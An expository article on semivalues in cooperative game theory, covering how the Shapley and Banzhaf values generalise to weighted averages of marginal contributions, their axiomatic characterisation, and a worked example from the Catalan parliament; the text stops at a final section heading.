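# Semivalues: how weights on coalition size generalise the Shapley and Banzhaf values, and which weights distribute the full value

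## Games, coalitions and marginal contributions

In cooperative game theory, a semivalue is a rule that scores each player of a game by a weighted average of what the player adds to groups of other players, with weights that depend only on the size of the group. Two well-known semivalues are the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value. Economists use the Shapley value mainly to divide joint earnings or costs, and political scientists use both to measure voting power. Each way of setting the weights gives a different semivalue, so there are infinitely many, but only the Shapley value gives scores that always add up to exactly what the players earn together.

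### Games and what players add

A cooperative game consists of a finite set N of n players and a function v that assigns a number v(S), the worth of S, to every subset S of N. Each subset is a coalition, and N itself is the grand coalition. The empty coalition has worth 0. Suppose firm A can earn 10 alone, firm B can earn 20 alone, and the two can earn 50 together. Then v(A) = 10, v(B) = 20 and v(AB) = 50. These three numbers fully define the game, which leaves out how the firms bargain and whether they get along.

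If the pair had earned 30 instead of 50, the game would be additive. Two coalitions with no members in common would always be worth the same together as the sum of their separate worths, so nobody would gain by cooperating. Both versions of the game are monotonic, meaning that a coalition never loses worth by adding a member.

Voting bodies can also be modelled as simple games, in which every coalition either wins, with worth 1, or loses, with worth 0. The empty coalition loses, the grand coalition wins, and any coalition that contains a winning one also wins. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) opens with a council of three members, A, B and C, who hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two of them can pass a proposal and none can do so alone, so their positions are identical, although A has more than three times as many votes as C. A simple game is fully determined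 by its minimal winning coalitions, the winning coalitions that would lose if any single member left. Here they are AB, AC and BC.

The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that does not contain i is v(S with i) minus v(S). Firm A contributes 10 when it joins nobody and 30 when it joins B; firm B contributes 20 and 40. In a game of n players each player has 2^(n−1) marginal contributions, one for every coalition of the others, and C(n−1,s) of these are to coalitions of exactly s others. (C(n−1,s) is the number of ways to choose s things from n−1.)

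In a simple game, a marginal contribution is either 0 or 1. It is 1 when the player turns a losing coalition into a winning one, which is called a swing. The 15% member of Napel's council has two swings, one when joining A and one when joining B. The member has no swing when alone, because 15% is too little to win, or when joining A and B together, because they have already won. The other two members also have two swings each.

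Suppose the votes stay the same but proposals now need a two-thirds majority. A and B together have 85% and can still pass proposals, but A and C have only 63% and B and C only 52%, so member C never changes an outcome. A player whose marginal contributions are all zero, like C, is a null player. Napel uses "dummy player" as a synonym, but some of the literature on values reserves that term for a player who adds the same amount, v(i), to every coalition. In the additive version of the two-firm game, firm A would be a dummy in that sense but not a null player.

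The two-thirds council is also an example of a unanimity game: a coalition has worth 1 exactly when it contains a fixed set T, in this case A and B. Each nonempty coalition T has its own unanimity game, so n players have 2^n − 1 of them, and they work as building blocks. Every game is a sum of multiples of unanimity games in exactly one way, as Carreras and Giménez (2010), in *Semivalues*, recall in setting out their framework. The multiple that belongs to T is the dividend of T. Its formula is

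dividend of T = sum over all S contained in T of (−1)^(t−s) v(S),

where t and s are the sizes of T and S. In practice it is easier to start from single players and work upwards, since the dividend of T is v(T) minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside T. For the two firms this gives 10 for A, 20 for B and 50 − 10 − 20 = 20 for the pair, which is the surplus that neither can produce without the other.

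Dividends can be negative. Under simple majority in the three-member council, single members have dividend 0 and each pair has dividend 1. The pairs' dividends sum to 3, but the grand coalition is worth 1, so its dividend is −2.

### Dividing a total and valuing a position

People want a number for each player for two reasons. They may need to divide v(N), as when the firms have 50 to split. Or they may want to judge what a position in the game is worth to whoever holds it, as an investor might before buying firm A, or a country before accepting a seat on a council. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) begin from this distinction in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*. They want functions that describe "the prospects of playing different roles in a game", and they distinguish these from fair division, where they regard efficiency as a natural requirement.

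A rule is efficient if its payoffs add up to v(N) in every game. Giving each player what the player could earn alone is not efficient, because the two firms would get 10 and 20, leaving 20 of their 50 undistributed. Giving each player the marginal contribution to all the others is not efficient either, because the firms would get 30 and 40, which is 20 more than they have. Yet both rules pay out exactly the right sum, 30, in the additive version of the game, so matching the total in one game does not make a rule efficient.

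For someone dividing money the case for efficiency is plain enough: a shortfall leaves part of the money unclaimed, and an overshoot promises money that does not exist. Neither worry arises when the aim is to value a position. Consider a committee of three equal members. Under majority rule each has two swings. Under unanimity each has one, which comes when the other two have already agreed. If the members were splitting a prize of 1, equal treatment would give each a third under either rule. An assessment of how often a member can affect the outcome could reasonably come out lower under unanimity for all three at once, and then the sum would fall too. (Which of these "voting power" ought to mean is an old dispute.)

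### How the family came about

*Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) describes Lionel Penrose's 1946 work, written with the new United Nations in view, as the first properly scientific study of voting power. Penrose, who worked mainly in genetics and psychiatry, supposed that the other voters vote at random. He measured a voter's power by how far the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half, which equals half the chance of being decisive, but hardly anyone noticed his work. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published his value for cooperative games. He said he was interested in what the prospect of having to play a game is worth to a player, but he made efficiency one of his axioms, and most game theorists have read the result as a share of a fixed prize. Shapley and Martin Shubik applied the value to legislatures in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of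 Power in a Committee System* (1954), hoping to expose biases that the designers of a voting system had neither intended nor suspected. John Banzhaf, a lawyer prompted by US Supreme Court rulings on the equal worth of votes, thought the game-theoretic assumptions behind the Shapley–Shubik index unreasonable for a legislature. In 1965 he proposed counting the voting combinations in which a legislator can alter the result, unknowingly reinventing the core of Penrose's idea. Guillermo Owen later extended Banzhaf's measure from voting games to all cooperative games. In a paper circulated in 1979 and published in 1981, Dubey, Neyman and Weber dropped efficiency, kept the other axioms, and worked out all the rules that remain, which are the semivalues.

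Shapley's efficiency axiom, as stated in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, also guarantees that a null player gets nothing, so removing the axiom entirely would remove that guarantee. The axiom covers any coalition T for which the worth of every coalition S equals the worth of the part of S inside T, and it requires the members of T to receive v(T) between them. The grand coalition N always qualifies as T, so payoffs must add up to v(N). If player i is null, N without i also qualifies, so the other players must receive v(N without i), which equals v(N), and nothing remains for i. Dubey and colleagues preserve the guarantee by requiring that each player in an additive game receives exactly the player's own worth, which keeps payoffs to a sensible scale without fixing their total in other games. Their remaining axioms are linearity, symmetry and monotonicity.

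### A parliament with five parties

Carreras and Giménez illustrate their results with the weighted majority game [68; 46, 42, 23, 15, 9], which they identify as the Parliament of Catalonia in the 2003–2007 legislature. The first number is the quota, and the others are the seats held by parties 1 to 5. A coalition wins if it holds at least 68 of the 135 seats, which is the smallest outright majority.

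The minimal winning coalitions, with their seats in parentheses, are 12 (88), 13 (69), 145 (70), 234 (80) and 235 (74), where 12 means parties 1 and 2 together. Parties 2 and 3 together have 65 seats, three too few to win, and parties 2, 4 and 5 have 66, two too few.

The table gives the number of swings each party has, according to how many other parties are already in the coalition when it joins.

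| Party | Seats | Joining 1 other | Joining 2 others | Joining 3 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 42 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 23 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 15 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All five | 135 | 4 | 18 | 4 |

The table omits the columns for joining nobody and joining all four others because both would contain only zeros. No party has 68 seats by itself, and any four parties have at least 89.

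The 4 in party 2's row is the number of pairs, out of the six it might join, that lose without party 2 and win with it. These pairs are parties 1 and 4, 1 and 5, 3 and 4, and 3 and 5, with 61, 55, 38 and 32 seats. Parties 1 and 3 already win with 69 seats. Parties 4 and 5 have 24, and party 2's 42 seats bring them only to 66, which still loses.

Party 4 also has six pairs it can join. Parties 1 and 2 win without it, as do parties 1 and 3. Parties 2 and 5 have 51 seats and parties 3 and 5 have 32, and both pairs still lose when party 4 adds its 15. The other two pairs win only with party 4, which takes parties 1 and 5 from 55 seats to 70 and parties 2 and 3 from 65 to 80. Party 4's count for pairs is therefore 2.

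The table's columns for one other and three others are identical because the number of seats is odd, so whenever a coalition falls short of a majority, the parties outside it have one. Suppose party i has a swing on joining S. Since S loses without i, everyone outside S, including i, would win together. Since S wins with i, the outsiders without i would lose. Party i therefore also has a swing on joining those remaining outsiders, and if S has one member, there are three of them. For example, party 2 has a swing on joining party 1, so it also has one on joining parties 3, 4 and 5.

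Parties 2 and 3 have the same row although one has 42 seats and the other 23. Swapping them in the list of minimal winning coalitions only exchanges 12 and 13, so the two hold the same position in the game. The same is true of parties 4 and 5. The same coalitions would win if the parties had 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 seats and the quota were 5. Similarly, one vote each and a quota of two would describe Napel's council as well as the percentages do.

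Carreras and Giménez derive a polynomial that gives the dividends of the game. Each of the five minimal winning coalitions has dividend 1. Coalition 123 and the five coalitions of four parties each have dividend −1. The grand coalition has dividend 2, and every other coalition has 0. The dividends of any game sum to the worth of the grand coalition, which here is 5 − 6 + 2 = 1.

A semivalue weights marginal contributions by coalition size alone, so the rows of the table contain everything about this parliament that any semivalue can use. The weights are never negative, and each entry in party 1's row is at least as large as the entry in the same column of party 2's row. The same holds for party 2 compared with party 4. So no semivalue can rank party 2 above party 1, or party 4 above party 2. The choice of weights here can change only the gaps between the parties' scores and the sum of those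 scores.

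## What a semivalue is

For a fixed set N of n players, a semivalue gives player i the score

ψ_i(v) = sum over all coalitions S without i of p(s) × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where s is the number of players in S. The coalition weights p(0), p(1), ..., p(n−1) are the same for every player and in every game. None of them is negative, and they satisfy

sum over s from 0 to n−1 of C(n−1,s) × p(s) = 1.

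There are C(n−1,s) coalitions of the other players with s members, so this condition makes the weights on all 2^(n−1) marginal contributions add up to 1. The score is therefore a weighted average of the player's marginal contributions and always lies within their range.

In the two-firm game, firm A's score is 10p(0) + 30p(1) and firm B's is 20p(0) + 40p(1). If both weights are 1/2, the firms get 20 and 30. If p(0) = 1, they get 10 and 20, and if p(1) = 1, they get 30 and 40. The last two pairs are the earlier payoffs that fell 20 short of the full value and exceeded it by 20, so both of those inefficient rules are semivalues.

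### Weight per coalition and weight per size

The number p(s) is the weight on a single marginal contribution to a coalition of s other players. The size weight q(s) = C(n−1,s) × p(s) is the total weight on all coalitions of that size. In terms of q, player i's score is the sum over s of q(s) times i's average marginal contribution to coalitions of s other players.

People often confuse the two kinds of weight because "equal weights" is ambiguous. Equal weights on coalitions (p) give the Banzhaf value, and equal weights on sizes (q) give the Shapley value. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) says that the Shapley value "uniformly weighs strata of coalition sizes", while the Banzhaf value is uniform over subsets. That paper uses the letter w for the weight on each coalition, but *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) uses it for the weight on each size, which makes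 the Banzhaf weights C(n−1,k)/2^(n−1). Anyone who copies a list of weights from one convention into the other will usually get a different semivalue or a rule that is not a semivalue. Adding up the list shows which kind it contains, because size weights add up to 1. With five players, the Banzhaf coalition weights are 1/16 each and add up to only 5/16.

Size weights make the score convenient to estimate. As *Seeing Through Distractions* describes, one can draw a size at random with probabilities q(s), pick a coalition of that size uniformly at random, and record the marginal contribution. The average over many draws approaches the score.

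The index can also cause confusion, because papers count coalition size differently. Carreras and Giménez include the player in the coalition, so their weights run from p_1 to p_n, and their p_1 is the weight p(0) on joining an empty coalition. Lange and Kóczy do the same in *Power indices expressed in terms of minimal winning coalitions*. Their formulas have s − 1 wherever the formulas here have s.

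### The four axioms

Dubey and colleagues define a semivalue by four axioms and then derive the formula.

- Linearity: if a game is a sum of multiples of other games, each player's score is the same sum of multiples of the player's scores in those games.
- Symmetry: relabelling the players relabels their scores and changes nothing else.
- Monotonicity: in a monotonic game no player has a negative score.
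- Projection: in an additive game each player's score is the player's own worth.

Every rule of the weighted form satisfies the four axioms. Marginal contributions are linear in the game, the weights depend only on coalition size, a monotonic game has no negative marginal contributions, and in an additive game all of a player's marginal contributions equal v(i), so their weighted average does too. Showing that no other rule satisfies all four is harder.

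Suppose ψ satisfies the axioms. Then it must give null players 0, which needs proof because no axiom states it. Let i be a null player in v, and let c be at least as large as the absolute value of every marginal contribution in v. Let a be the additive game in which i is worth 0 and every other player is worth c. Then a + v and a − v are both monotonic, because i's marginal contributions are 0 and every other player's are between 0 and 2c. By monotonicity, i's score is at least 0 in both games. Projection gives ψ_i(a) = 0, so by linearity those scores are ψ_i(v) and −ψ_i(v). Both are at least 0, so ψ_i(v) = 0.

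Monotonicity is essential here. Consider the rule that gives each player i the amount v(i), then splits any surplus or shortfall relative to v(N) equally among all players. It satisfies linearity, symmetry, projection and even efficiency. Suppose that in a three-player game A is a null player, while B and C are worth 1 each alone and 1 together. The individual amounts add up to 2, but v(N) is 1, so each player loses 1/3 and A's score is −1/3. The game is monotonic, so this negative score violates the monotonicity axiom.

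The rest of the proof uses unanimity games. Every game is a linear combination of these, so by linearity the rule is determined by its scores on them. In the unanimity game on T, players outside T are null and get 0. By symmetry, all members of T get the same score g(t), which depends only on the size t of T. The n numbers g(1), ..., g(n) therefore determine the rule, and the linear, symmetric rules that give null players nothing form a space of at most n dimensions.

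Dubey and colleagues state this bound for all linear symmetric rules, but it is wrong without the null-player property. Symmetry alone lets the players outside T all have the same nonzero score, which leaves two free numbers for each size of T below n and one for size n, or 2n − 1 in total. Their theorem still holds, because the null-player property follows from their axioms. Einy and Haimanko, in *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom*, adapt the argument to voting games and include the null-player property among their axioms, so their count is correct.

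Now let R_s be the one-size rule that gives each player the average of the player's marginal contributions to coalitions of exactly s others. There are n such rules, for s from 0 to n − 1, and each is linear, symmetric and gives null players nothing. To see that they are independent, take the threshold game w_k, in which a coalition is worth 1 exactly when it has more than k members. A player makes a difference there only by joining exactly k others. So R_k gives every player 1 in w_k, while all the other one-size rules give 0, and R_k cannot be a combination of them. Since n independent rules in a space of at most n dimensions form a basis, there is exactly one list of numbers with

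ψ = q(0)R_0 + q(1)R_1 + ... + q(n−1)R_(n−1).

In the threshold game w_k this rule gives each player q(k). The game is monotonic, so q(k) cannot be negative. In the game where a coalition is worth 1 exactly when it contains player 1, player 1 adds 1 to every coalition, so player 1's score is the sum of all the q(s). This game is additive, so by projection that sum is 1. Dividing each q(s) by C(n−1,s) gives the coalition weights p(s), which completes the proof. The proof also shows how to identify an unfamiliar semivalue, since its scores in the n threshold games are its size weights.

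A different proof, by Robert Weber, shows more clearly what each axiom contributes. *Axiomatic characterizations of generalized values*, by Marichal, Kojadinovic and Fujimoto, extends it to rules that score whole coalitions as well as single players. Linearity alone makes a player's score a weighted sum of the worths of all coalitions. If a player who adds v(i) to every coalition must also receive v(i), the score becomes a weighted sum of the player's marginal contributions, with weights that add up to 1. Monotonicity then makes the weights nonnegative, and symmetry, applied last, makes them depend only on coalition size. Without symmetry, each player may have a separate set of weights on individual coalitions. For example, a rule can put the players in a fixed order and give each player what they add to the players before them. If firm A is first, it gets 10 and firm B gets 40.

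Marichal and colleagues also show that additivity can replace linearity. Additivity means that a player's score in the sum of two games is the sum of their scores in each. It implies that multiplying a game by a rational number multiplies the scores by the same number. Monotonicity extends this to irrational multiples, because it bounds their scores between those of nearby rational multiples.

### A catalogue of weights

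The table lists the schemes that come up most often, with their size weights for five players.

| Semivalue | p(s) | q(s) | q(0) to q(4) for n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/(n × C(n−1,s)) | 1/n | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/5 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2^(n−1) | C(n−1,s)/2^(n−1) | (1, 4, 6, 4, 1)/16 |
| Binomial, probability α | α^s (1−α)^(n−1−s) | C(n−1,s) α^s (1−α)^(n−1−s) | (81, 108, 54, 12, 1)/256 for α = 1/4 |
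| Dictatorial | 1 if s = 0, otherwise 0 | the same | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Marginal | 1 if s = n−1, otherwise 0 | the same | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Arithmetic (n = 5) | (5−s)/48 | C(4,s) × (5−s)/48 | (5, 16, 18, 8, 1)/48 |

The Shapley weights, which are the only efficient ones, come from random orderings. If all n! orders of arrival are equally likely, player i is equally likely to find any number of players from 0 to n − 1 already there, and all groups of a given size are equally likely. Under the Banzhaf value, every coalition of the other players is equally likely, so middle sizes get more weight because there are more coalitions of those sizes. With five players, size 2 gets 6/16 of the weight under Banzhaf and 1/5 under Shapley.

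In a binomial semivalue, each of the other players joins a coalition independently with probability α. Setting α = 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value. Setting α = 0 gives the dictatorial index, which assigns each player v(i), and setting α = 1 gives the marginal index, which assigns v(N) − v(N without i). Carreras and Giménez trace these two extreme cases to Guillermo Owen. In a simple game, the dictatorial index is 1 for players who can win alone and 0 for everyone else, while the marginal index is 1 for a player without whom no coalition can win.

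Carreras and Giménez call a semivalue arithmetic if its coalition weights change by a constant step from each size to the next. Their example has the p weights 5/48, 4/48, 3/48, 2/48 and 1/48. Coalitions of the other players have (n−1)/2 members on average, so the condition on the total forces the p weights to be centred on the Banzhaf weight, 1/2^(n−1), and only the step can be chosen. With five players the centre is 1/16, or 3/48, and the step can be at most 1/32 up or down, because a larger step would make a weight at one end negative.

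### The scores in the five-party parliament

Each party's score in the Catalan parliament is the weighted sum of its swings. The Shapley weights for joining one, two and three other parties are p(1) = 1/20, p(2) = 1/30 and p(3) = 1/20. Party 1 has 2, 6 and 2 swings at these sizes, so it scores 2/20 + 6/30 + 2/20 = 2/5. Party 2 scores 1/20 + 4/30 + 1/20 = 7/30, and party 4 scores 2/30 = 1/15. The Banzhaf weight is 1/16 for every swing, so the five parties, with 10, 6, 6, 2 and 2 swings, score 5/8, 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8.

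| Weights | Party 1 | Parties 2 and 3, each | Parties 4 and 5, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 2/5 | 7/30 | 1/15 |
| Banzhaf | 5/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Arithmetic, (5, 4, 3, 2, 1)/48 | 5/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Binomial, α = 1/4 | 57/128 | 33/128 | 9/128 |
| Dictatorial or marginal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dividends give a second way to calculate the same scores. A player's score is the sum of g(t) times the dividend of T over all coalitions T that contain the player, where t is the size of T and g(t) is the score of each member of T in the unanimity game on T. For the Shapley value, g(t) = 1/t, so the members of each coalition split its dividend equally. For the Banzhaf value, g(t) = 1/2^(t−1). Party 1 belongs to two pairs with dividend 1, one coalition of three with dividend 1 and another with dividend −1, four coalitions of four with dividend −1, and the grand coalition with dividend 2. Its Shapley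 score is 2/2 + 0 − 4/4 + 2/5 = 2/5, as before. Its Banzhaf score is 2/2 + 0 − 4/8 + 2/16 = 5/8.

Party 1 has 5 times the score of party 4 under Banzhaf, 6 times under Shapley, and 6⅓ times under the binomial weights with α = 1/4. But every semivalue gives parties 2 and 3 a score halfway between those of the largest party and the two smallest, because at each coalition size party 1 leads party 2 by the same number of swings as party 2 leads party 4 (1, 2 and 1).

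### Why two sets of weights agree

The Banzhaf and arithmetic weights differ, but they give identical scores here because the swing counts are symmetric. Exactly one of each coalition and its complement has a majority, so every party has as many swings on joining s others as on joining 4 − s. Reversing the order of the weights therefore does not change the scores. The arithmetic weights, (5, 4, 3, 2, 1)/48, give the same scores as their reverse, (1, 2, 3, 4, 5)/48, and so does the average of the two lists. That average is 3/48 = 1/16 at every size, which is the Banzhaf weight. For the same reason, the binomial weights for α = 3/4 reproduce the row for α = 1/4.

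In any game of this type, every arithmetic semivalue gives the Banzhaf scores, regardless of the slope of the weights or the number of parties.

The general idea behind it is duality. In the dual of a game, a coalition S is worth v(N) − v(N without S). As Abe (2026) explains in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, the winning coalitions in the dual of a voting game are those that can block everyone else from winning in the original. What player i adds to a coalition of s others in the dual is what i adds to the remaining n − 1 − s players in the original. So applying a semivalue to the dual is the same as applying the reversed weights to the original game. The parliament and Napel's council under simple majority are their own duals, but a body that needs unanimity is not. If all five parties had to agree, the arithmetic weights would give each party 1/48. In the dual, where any party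 wins alone, they would give each 5/48. The Banzhaf and Shapley weights are the same when reversed, so they give each party the same value in both games, 1/16 under Banzhaf and 1/5 under Shapley.

### Voting games and the transfer axiom

Linearity is awkward for a theory confined to simple games. Add two simple games and the grand coalition is worth 2, so the sum is not a simple game and the axiom has nothing to apply to. Pradeep Dubey found a substitute in 1975, which later writers call the transfer axiom. For two simple games v and w, let a coalition win in "v or w" if it wins in at least one of them, and in "v and w" if it wins in both. These are simple games again. The axiom requires

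score in (v or w) + score in (v and w) = score in v + score in w

for every player. Any linear rule satisfies it, because each coalition's worths have the same sum on both sides.

Transfer can replace linearity in the proof. Every simple game is an "or" of unanimity games, one for each minimal winning coalition. Applying the axiom repeatedly, as Einy and Haimanko do, expresses the scores in any simple game as sums and differences of scores in unanimity games. In the three-member council under simple majority, for example, the scores are the sum of those in the unanimity games on AB, AC and BC, minus twice those in the unanimity game on ABC. These coefficients are again the dividends. With symmetry and the null-player property, n numbers determine the rule as before, and the scores in threshold games, which are simple, give the weights.

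It is less clear whether the axiom expresses a compelling idea about power. Malawski calls it mathematically convenient but without a natural interpretation. Later authors have offered plainer equivalents. In one from 2005, cited by Abe, adding the same set of winning coalitions to two different games changes each player's power by the same amount in both. Lange and Kóczy use a version by Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano, which requires that when a single minimal winning coalition stops winning, the effect on each player's power is the same in every game where that coalition was minimal. This version is easier to picture but demanding, because losing a winning coalition must reduce a player's power by as much when the player has twenty others as when the player has none.

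Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, assumes that a player's power score is a sum over coalitions, where each coalition contributes one constant if it wins and another if it loses. He notes that this form follows from the transfer requirement. He also requires that the score lie between 0 and 1, and that a player who adds v(i) to every coalition score v(i). Together these conditions make the score a weighted average of swings, and adding symmetry makes it a semivalue.

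According to Carreras, Freixas and Puente (2003), in *Semivalues as power indices*, Weber first suggested the idea of a semivalue, and did so for simple games. Their own theorem derives the weighted formula on simple games from transfer, symmetry, positivity and the dummy-player property. They assume the dummy-player property directly, which avoids a comparison with a large additive game that would not be simple. Ezra Einy had already proved, in *Semivalues of Simple Games* (1987), that each semivalue on simple games extends in exactly one way to a semivalue on all games. The semivalues used for voting therefore correspond one-to-one with the semivalues on all games.

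Abe shows that a weaker transfer axiom is enough to characterise the Shapley–Shubik index, which is the Shapley value applied to voting games. If a rule must give the same scores in a game and its dual, transfer need only hold for games in which no player has a veto. The other axioms are efficiency, equal treatment of interchangeable players and the null-player property.

### Regular semivalues

A semivalue is regular if all its coalition weights are positive. All of a player's marginal contributions then count towards the player's value, as Amer and Giménez (2006) note in *An axiomatic characterization for regular semivalues*. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are regular, as are the arithmetic example and every binomial semivalue with α strictly between 0 and 1. If there are at least two players, the dictatorial and marginal indices are not regular.

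In a monotonic game, a regular semivalue gives 0 only to null players, because a single positive marginal contribution makes the average positive. Other semivalues can give 0 to players who are not null, as the dictatorial and marginal indices do for every party in the parliament.

*On ordinal equivalence of power measures given by regular semivalues* (Carreras and Freixas, 2008) proves that all regular semivalues rank the players in the same order in weakly linear simple games, a class that includes all weighted majority games. In the parliament, they all rank party 1 strictly above parties 2 and 3, and rank those two strictly above parties 4 and 5. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are both regular semivalues, so in weighted voting they can differ on how much power each player has but not on the ranking.

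Outside voting, two semivalues can rank the same two players in opposite orders. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1, 0 and 0 alone, the pairs 12, 13 and 23 are worth 2, 1 and 3, and all three together are worth 3. Player 1 adds 1 to the empty coalition, 1.5 on average to a coalition of one other player, and 0 to the coalition of both others. The corresponding amounts for player 2 are 0, 2 and 2. The Shapley value is 5/6 for player 1 and 4/3 for player 2, so player 2 ranks higher. The binomial semivalue with α = 1/4, whose size weights for three players are 9/16, 6/16 and 1/16, ranks player 1 higher, with scores of 9/8 for player 1 and 7/8 for player 2.

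### Power indices that are not semivalues

The best-known indices outside the family use only minimal winning coalitions. The Deegan–Packel index treats all minimal winning coalitions as equally likely and divides each one's prize equally among its members. The Holler index, or public good index, is the number of minimal winning coalitions a player belongs to, divided by the sum of these numbers over all players. Lange and Kóczy point out that both indices fail the transfer axiom even before normalisation.

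The parliament example shows that neither the Holler index nor the Deegan–Packel index is a semivalue. Parties 1, 2 and 3 each belong to three of the five minimal winning coalitions, and parties 4 and 5 each belong to two, so the Holler index is 3/13 for the first three parties and 2/13 for the others. The Deegan–Packel index is 4/15 for party 1, 7/30 for parties 2 and 3, and 2/15 for parties 4 and 5. Every semivalue puts party 2 halfway between parties 1 and 4. Under Holler, party 2 is level with party 1, and under Deegan–Packel, the gap between parties 2 and 4 is three times the gap between parties 1 and 2. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would not put party 2 halfway under either index.

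The normalised Banzhaf index divides each player's swings by the total number of swings, which gives 5/13, 3/13, 3/13, 1/13 and 1/13 in the parliament. Weber observed in 1979 that most applications of the Banzhaf value had used this form. Within one game, the division only rescales the scores. But the divisor changes from game to game, and the index loses additivity as a result of the rescaling, as *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) notes.

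On simple games, normalising the Banzhaf index also makes it violate transfer, which requires a player's scores in v and w to have the same sum as their scores in "v or w" and "v and w". In a three-player example, v and w are the unanimity games on AB and on AC. The normalised index gives A 1/2 in each, for a sum of 1. In "v or w", A has three swings and B and C have one each, so A gets 3/5. In "v and w", all three players must agree, so A gets 1/3. These two scores add up to 14/15. Without the normalisation, A's Banzhaf scores are 1/2 and 1/2 in the original games and 3/4 and 1/4 in the combined ones, and both pairs add up to 1.

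## Why only equal weight on every coalition size distributes the full value

The Shapley scores of the five Catalan parties add up to 1, the worth of the grand coalition. Their Banzhaf scores add up to 13/8, and their scores under the binomial weights with α = 1/4 add up to 141/128. For any semivalue, the sum of all the players' scores depends only on the size weights and on how the average worth of a coalition changes with its size.

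### Counting the total payout

Let A(s) be the average worth of all coalitions with s members. A(0) is 0 because the empty coalition is worth nothing, and A(n) is v(N) because N is the only coalition with n members.

Now fix a size s and add up, over all players, the marginal contributions to coalitions of exactly s others. Each contribution is a difference v(S with i) − v(S). A coalition with s + 1 members appears s + 1 times with a plus sign, because any of its members could be the one who joins last. A coalition with s members appears n − s times with a minus sign, once for each outsider who could join it. The sum is therefore

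(s+1) × C(n,s+1) × A(s+1) − (n−s) × C(n,s) × A(s).

The multipliers of A(s+1) and A(s) are equal, because both count the ways to pick a coalition of s players and one more player to join it. There are n × C(n−1,s) ways, since there are n choices for the joining player and then C(n−1,s) choices for the coalition. The sum is therefore n × C(n−1,s) × [A(s+1) − A(s)].

A semivalue puts the weight p(s) on each of these marginal contributions, and C(n−1,s) × p(s) is the size weight q(s). Adding up over all sizes gives

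total payout = n × sum over s from 0 to n−1 of q(s) × [A(s+1) − A(s)].

In the two-firm game, the firms are worth 10 and 20 alone and 50 together, so A(1) = 15 and A(2) = 50. The average worth rises by 15 and then by 35, so the total payout is 2 × [15q(0) + 35q(1)]. The total is 30 with all the weight on joining nobody, 70 with all the weight on joining the other firm, and 50 with half on each.

### Equal weights and the threshold games

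Under the Shapley value every q(s) is 1/n, which cancels the n in front of the sum. What remains is

[A(1) − A(0)] + [A(2) − A(1)] + ... + [A(n) − A(n−1)].

Every average between A(0) and A(n) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to A(n) − A(0). This equals v(N), so the Shapley value is efficient.

No other semivalue is efficient. In the threshold game w_s, where coalitions of more than s members win, every player scores q(s), so the total payout is n × q(s). The grand coalition is worth 1, so an efficient rule must have q(s) = 1/n. There is a threshold game for every s from 0 to n − 1, so every size weight must be 1/n.

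With five players, the threshold games are the voting rules under which a proposal needs the support of at least one, two, three, four or five members to pass. The players' Banzhaf values sum to 5/16, 5/4, 15/8, 5/4 and 5/16 respectively, so they don't add up to the full value of 1 in any of the five games.

Equal size weights also follow from a slightly weaker condition, that a semivalue has the same total payout in all n threshold games. Because the weights add up to 1, each must be 1/n. Einy and Haimanko derive equal total payouts from their gain-loss axiom, under which no change of game can make one player stronger without making another weaker. They note that Blair and McLean had assumed this directly in 1990, for a player judging how attractive different games are to play. There is also a proof by calculus for rules that apply to player sets of every size.

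### The parliament

In the parliament, two of the ten pairs of parties win (12 and 13), and so do eight of the ten coalitions of three (all except 245 and 345). The average worth of a coalition is therefore 0, 0.2, 0.8, 1 and 1 for sizes 1 to 5.

| Joining | Average worth before | Average worth after | Rise | Shapley size weight | Banzhaf size weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/16 |
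| 1 other | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1/5 | 4/16 |
| 2 others | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1/5 | 6/16 |
| 3 others | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 1/5 | 4/16 |
| 4 others | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/16 |

The total payout is 5 × [0.2q(1) + 0.6q(2) + 0.2q(3)], or q(1) + 3q(2) + q(3). Under Shapley this is 5/5 = 1, and under Banzhaf it is (4 + 18 + 4)/16 = 13/8. The Banzhaf total exceeds 1 because Banzhaf puts the most weight on the middle sizes, where the average worth rises fastest. It puts only 2/16 of its weight on joining nobody or joining all four others, where a player adds no worth, while Shapley puts 2/5 of its weight there.

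Carreras and Giménez also arrive at 13/8, but for the arithmetic weights and using the dividends. If each of the t members of T scores g(t) in the unanimity game on T, together they receive t × g(t). The total payout of any game is therefore the sum of its dividends, each multiplied by t × g(t). The parliament's dividends add up to 2 for pairs, 2 for coalitions of three, −5 for coalitions of four and 2 for the grand coalition.

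| Weights | Factor for pairs | For threes | For fours | For all five | Total payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5/16 | 13/8 |
| Arithmetic | 5/6 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 5/48 | 13/8 |

In this parliament, each party gets the same score under the Banzhaf weights as under the arithmetic weights, so the totals are equal even though the factors differ. Both sets of weights distribute more than the full value, although none of their factors is above 1, because they shrink the large negative dividend on coalitions of four more than the positive dividends on coalitions of two and three.

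### Paying out the full value in one game

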